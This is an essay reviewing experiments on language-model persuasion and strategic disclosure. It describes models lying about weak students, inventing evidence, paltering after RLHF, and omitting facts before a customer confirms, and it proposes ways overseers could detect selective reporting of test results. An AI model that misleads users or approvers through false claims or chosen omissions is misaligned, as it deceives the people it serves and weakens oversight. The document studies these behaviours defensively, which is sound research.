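In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had seven models try to persuade another model. They took 475 claims from collections of human arguments, including Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. One claim is that seatbelt laws exist partly to raise money from fines. The sender always argues for the claim. The receiver, the small model Llama-3.1-8B, rates its support from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the persuasion gain is the rise in its rating.

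| Sender | Average gain, one round | Average gain, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The larger models generally did better, and every sender did better when it had three rounds and could respond to the receiver's questions. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well be more persuasive.

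Cheng and You also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, with the persuasion gain as its reward. Training on about 2,700 examples raised its three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38, close to that of Llama-3.1-8B, but hardly changed its one-round gain. The model also became more persuasive with receivers it had not trained on. With the better of two training methods, its three-round gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 against Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.87 against Qwen2.5-7B.

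However, the largest gains are bigger than Bayesian persuasion allows. Messages cannot raise a rational receiver's belief on average, so a sender can raise the average rating only by moving beliefs just past the threshold between one rating and the next. If the seven ratings are evenly spaced along a probability scale, this raises the average rating by less than one point, whatever the sender reveals, but DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27 points. Either the receiver gave the messages too much weight, or its initial ratings of these claims were too low.

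The instructions make the receiver more likely to trust the sender too much. Cheng and You told the receiver that the sender wanted to influence it but would still use information objectively. They gave the sender no rule against false statements and rewarded it only for its effect on the receiver. In one published conversation, DeepSeek-R1 supports its case by claiming that a German school curriculum reduced "bullying stigma" by 40 percent, and the receiver cannot check the figure. A sender that can make up evidence can persuade more easily than one that must choose from real test results.

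Cheng and You also looked for signs of strategic disclosure. They use the similarity between messages as a rough measure of how much new information each message discloses, and the larger models' messages became less similar to one another as the conversations went on. This is weak evidence that the models were selecting facts, because a sender can vary its arguments without withholding anything.

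Forty-five people judged the receiver's reactions in three-round conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B, making 149 assessments. They considered the direction of the receiver's change of view reasonable 77 percent of the time after the first round and 85 percent after the third. On average, they rated the size of the change about 5 out of 7 for reasonableness. Nobody measured whether the same messages would have persuaded the judges. Cheng and You cite a 2024 study by Durmus and colleagues in which models' ratings of persuasiveness did not match human judgements well.

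### Finding the best disclosure policy

We can judge a sender's skill more precisely in a game with a known best policy. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses three such games. In one, a professor writes references for students, a third of whom are strong, and wants an employer to hire all of them. The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one, so its threshold is 0.5. Dividing the prior by the threshold gives a maximum hiring rate of two thirds, which the professor reaches by recommending every strong student and half of the weak ones. Another game is the courtroom example, except that the prosecutor selects from existing evidence instead of ordering an investigation.

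Language models with fixed weights play both sender and receiver. A search procedure proposes instructions for each side, on matters such as tone, then plays them against each other and keeps the most successful ones. The receiver sees the sender's main instructions, which takes the place of commitment. After about ten rounds of search, neither side could gain much by switching instructions. As the theory predicts, the senders described strong students accurately and described some of the weak ones as strong.

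Li, Lin and colleagues count that second kind of description as a lie. A message's literal truth makes no difference to a receiver who knows the policy, but it matters if a rule forbids false statements. Their results don't show how well the same models would do under such a rule.

They also report that models with ordinary safety training struggled to hide or blur relevant information, which slowed the search. To speed it up, they had another model grade how much each message hid, and the sender used the grades to revise its message. Leaving out this step made little difference to the final result, so the search could find ways to mislead without it. When the sender repeatedly faced a receiver that remembered earlier rounds, it first learned to lie more, then settled on a fairly low rate of lying because the receiver retaliated when it lied too much.

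Some models can also work out the theory's answers by reasoning. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) described persuasion and bargaining games to five models and compared their answers with known solutions in 62 settings. The answers of two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated with the solutions at 0.89 and 0.85, while those of the three chat models correlated at between 0.28 and 0.49.

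Lin and colleagues then had the two successful models negotiate over the disclosure policy. In a basic version played by o3, the two sides could share a total payoff of 2/3. If one side always made the proposals, it got 0.66 and left the other almost nothing. If they took turns, the side whose proposal was accepted got 0.49 on average. Lin and colleagues argue that a committed sender's power comes largely from making the first proposal, not only from what it knows. An overseer who announces a reporting rule before the agent proposes one might therefore get more information. Because the prompts told the models to be rational and self-interested, these results are weak evidence of what a model would do without such instructions.

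### Concealing information without lying

A model that can calculate the best policy may still fail to carry it out in conversation. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) had models play The Chameleon, a party game in which every player except one, the chameleon, knows which word on a public list is the secret word. Each player says one word, then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if the others fail to identify it, or if they identify it but it guesses the secret word. The other players must therefore reveal enough to recognise one another without giving the word away.

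In games with four players and 16 possible words, the GPT-5 players who knew the secret word never won against a GPT-5 chameleon, the player who didn't know it. They identified the chameleon in 64 percent of games, but it then always guessed the word correctly. They could have won 23 percent of games by ignoring the secret word and always voting for the first player. That vote would be right a quarter of the time, and the chameleon would then have a 1 in 16 chance of guessing the word.

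Telling the models to conceal more had little effect. Karabag and colleagues had more success adjusting the models' internal activations, after which the chameleon guessed the word much less often. They suggest that models have some internal grasp of how to conceal information but fail to judge how much their words reveal. Concealing information in an approval request may take less skill than in the game, since an agent can hide a failed test by not mentioning it.

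Training can also make agents conceal more. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training agents to protect the person they represent by choosing what to tell others. The paper covers only information that the person is free to keep private, and it requires the agents to be truthful. The trained agents leaked less information, apparently without misrepresenting facts more often, which suggests that developers can train a model to withhold more without also training it to lie. An agent trained to win approval could instead learn to withhold information from its own user.

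### Misleading claims after training on human feedback

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied assistants whose task was to help users, with no instruction to mislead them. One behaviour they measured was *paltering*, or misleading someone with literally true statements. For example, an assistant might mention an investment fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risks.

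Their main experiment takes place in a simulated shop. The user wants a product with a particular feature but can see only the prices, while the assistant has more information. Liang and colleagues controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest of three products. They then compared Llama-3-8B before and after training on human feedback (RLHF) that rewarded immediate user satisfaction:

| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | Claimed the product had it, after RLHF |
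|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common. When the assistant claimed that the product had the feature, its information therefore supported the claim 73 percent of the time before training and 39 percent afterwards. A shopper who ignored the assistant would already assume a 33 percent chance, so the claim had become almost useless to a sophisticated shopper, though a naive one would still believe it.

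Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to different answers in multiple-choice questions. They conclude that training made the model less committed to reporting the truth but not much more confused about what was true. This fits the prediction by Lang and colleagues that training favours whatever looks best to the evaluator.

A ban on false or unsupported statements would rule out the claims in the table but not paltering, which Liang and colleagues report became more frequent and more harmful after RLHF. They also found more paltering when they prompted models to reason step by step.

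Paltering is harder to measure than false claims, because someone has to decide whether a true statement is misleading. Liang and colleagues used another model to label the replies and compared its labels with human raters' labels. The raters agreed very little with one another on paltering and the other misleading styles in the study, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The labelling model matched the majority of raters 70 to 90 percent of the time, and always did when at least 80 percent of the raters agreed. The labels are therefore more reliable for blatant cases than for subtle ones. The training comparison used only two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and larger models with different training could behave differently.

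### Facts left out before a user confirms

Among these experiments, the one in *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to an approval request. It studied customer-service agents that can change a company's records but need the customer to make decisions first. The agent can see the company's rules and the customer's orders, which the customer, played by another model, usually cannot see.

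In one case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. The company's system could cancel only the whole order. One version of the agent explained this, and the customer decided to keep the order. The other version didn't mention it and asked the customer to confirm the reason for cancelling the hose. The customer confirmed, without knowing that the other items would be cancelled too.

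The second agent had to write private notes before each step, in a tool the customer could not see. Li, Oh and colleagues suspected that more thinking might not improve communication, and tested this with five models on retail, airline and phone tasks. Requiring the notes lowered the success rate in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and task. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 73 to 66 percent on the retail tasks but rose from 44 to 52 percent on the airline tasks. More private thinking also did not reliably lead to longer messages to the customer.

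To test whether missing information caused the failures, Li, Oh and colleagues took conversations that had gone wrong and added the missing information at the customer's last decision point before the agent first changed the records. They then let the conversation continue from there. The agent's first change was right significantly more often than when they added extra words or the agent's private notes instead. The failed conversations most often lacked corrections of the customer's mistaken assumptions and explanations of what the rules allowed. A prompt reminding the agent to disclose such information offset much of the harm from compulsory notes.

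The agents in this experiment had nothing to gain from leaving facts out, because a task counted as a success only if it ended with the right result. Their omissions therefore look like poor communication rather than an attempt to get the customer to agree, but they can still lead the customer to make the wrong decision. Careless omissions also make deliberate ones harder to detect, much as uninformed senders in Dye's model make it harder to tell when an informed sender is withholding something.

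An overseer could check whether an agent's omissions favour approval. An agent that leaves out 30 percent of its passed tests and 30 percent of its failed ones may just be writing short reports. If it leaves out 10 percent of the passes and 60 percent of the failures, it is selecting results in its own favour, whatever the reason. The overseer would need the full test log to calculate these rates.

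### Models as receivers

If an organisation has one model review another's requests, its choice of reviewer could matter a great deal. In Cheng and You's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 raised Llama-3.1-8B's support for a claim by 0.23 points in a single round, but raised Mistral-7B's by 1.48. The gap between these two receivers is much larger than the gap between the best and worst senders in the one-round results above.

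Giving models more information does not always improve outcomes when they negotiate with each other. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models in simulated markets, with copies of the same model playing every role. In the trading game, two agents exchange goods they value differently. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each name one price, and a trade happens only if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's.

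Under coarse disclosure, traders learned how the other side ranked the goods, and agents in the auction learned the order of the buyers' values and the sellers' costs. Under full disclosure, they learned the exact figures. The table shows the total gains from trade as a percentage of the maximum possible:

| Game and model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Trading, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
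| Trading, GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trading, GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trading, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Exact figures help agents find good trades, but they also show each agent how much it can demand. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and it costs the seller 40. A seller who knows the buyer's value may ask for 75, while a buyer who knows the seller's cost may offer 45. They don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of 60. In the trading game, Erdogan and colleagues found that under full disclosure, several models made more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total gain.

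These results don't justify keeping facts from an overseer, because the losses came from agents using the information against each other, whereas an overseer deciding alone can ignore a fact that doesn't help. The experimenters chose what to disclose, so the study does not test whether a model can detect that another agent has selected the facts. For a model that reviews approval requests, it would be more useful to compare its decisions after reading the agent's report with its decisions after reading the full record.

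### Testing a human approver

None of these experiments measures how an AI system selects true facts for a human who must approve its action. Cheng and You's participants judged another model's reactions, and the customers in the service experiment were simulated.

To test this directly, researchers could give an agent the results of ten checks on a proposed action and let it choose which to report, as long as it reports them truthfully. One group of people would decide after reading the agent's report, and another after seeing all ten results. If the first group approved more unsafe actions, the difference would measure how far the agent had steered them. Researchers could run the test once with an instruction to win approval and once with only an instruction to report on the action. The first version would test how well the agent can steer people, and the second would show whether it selects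 facts in its own favour without being asked.
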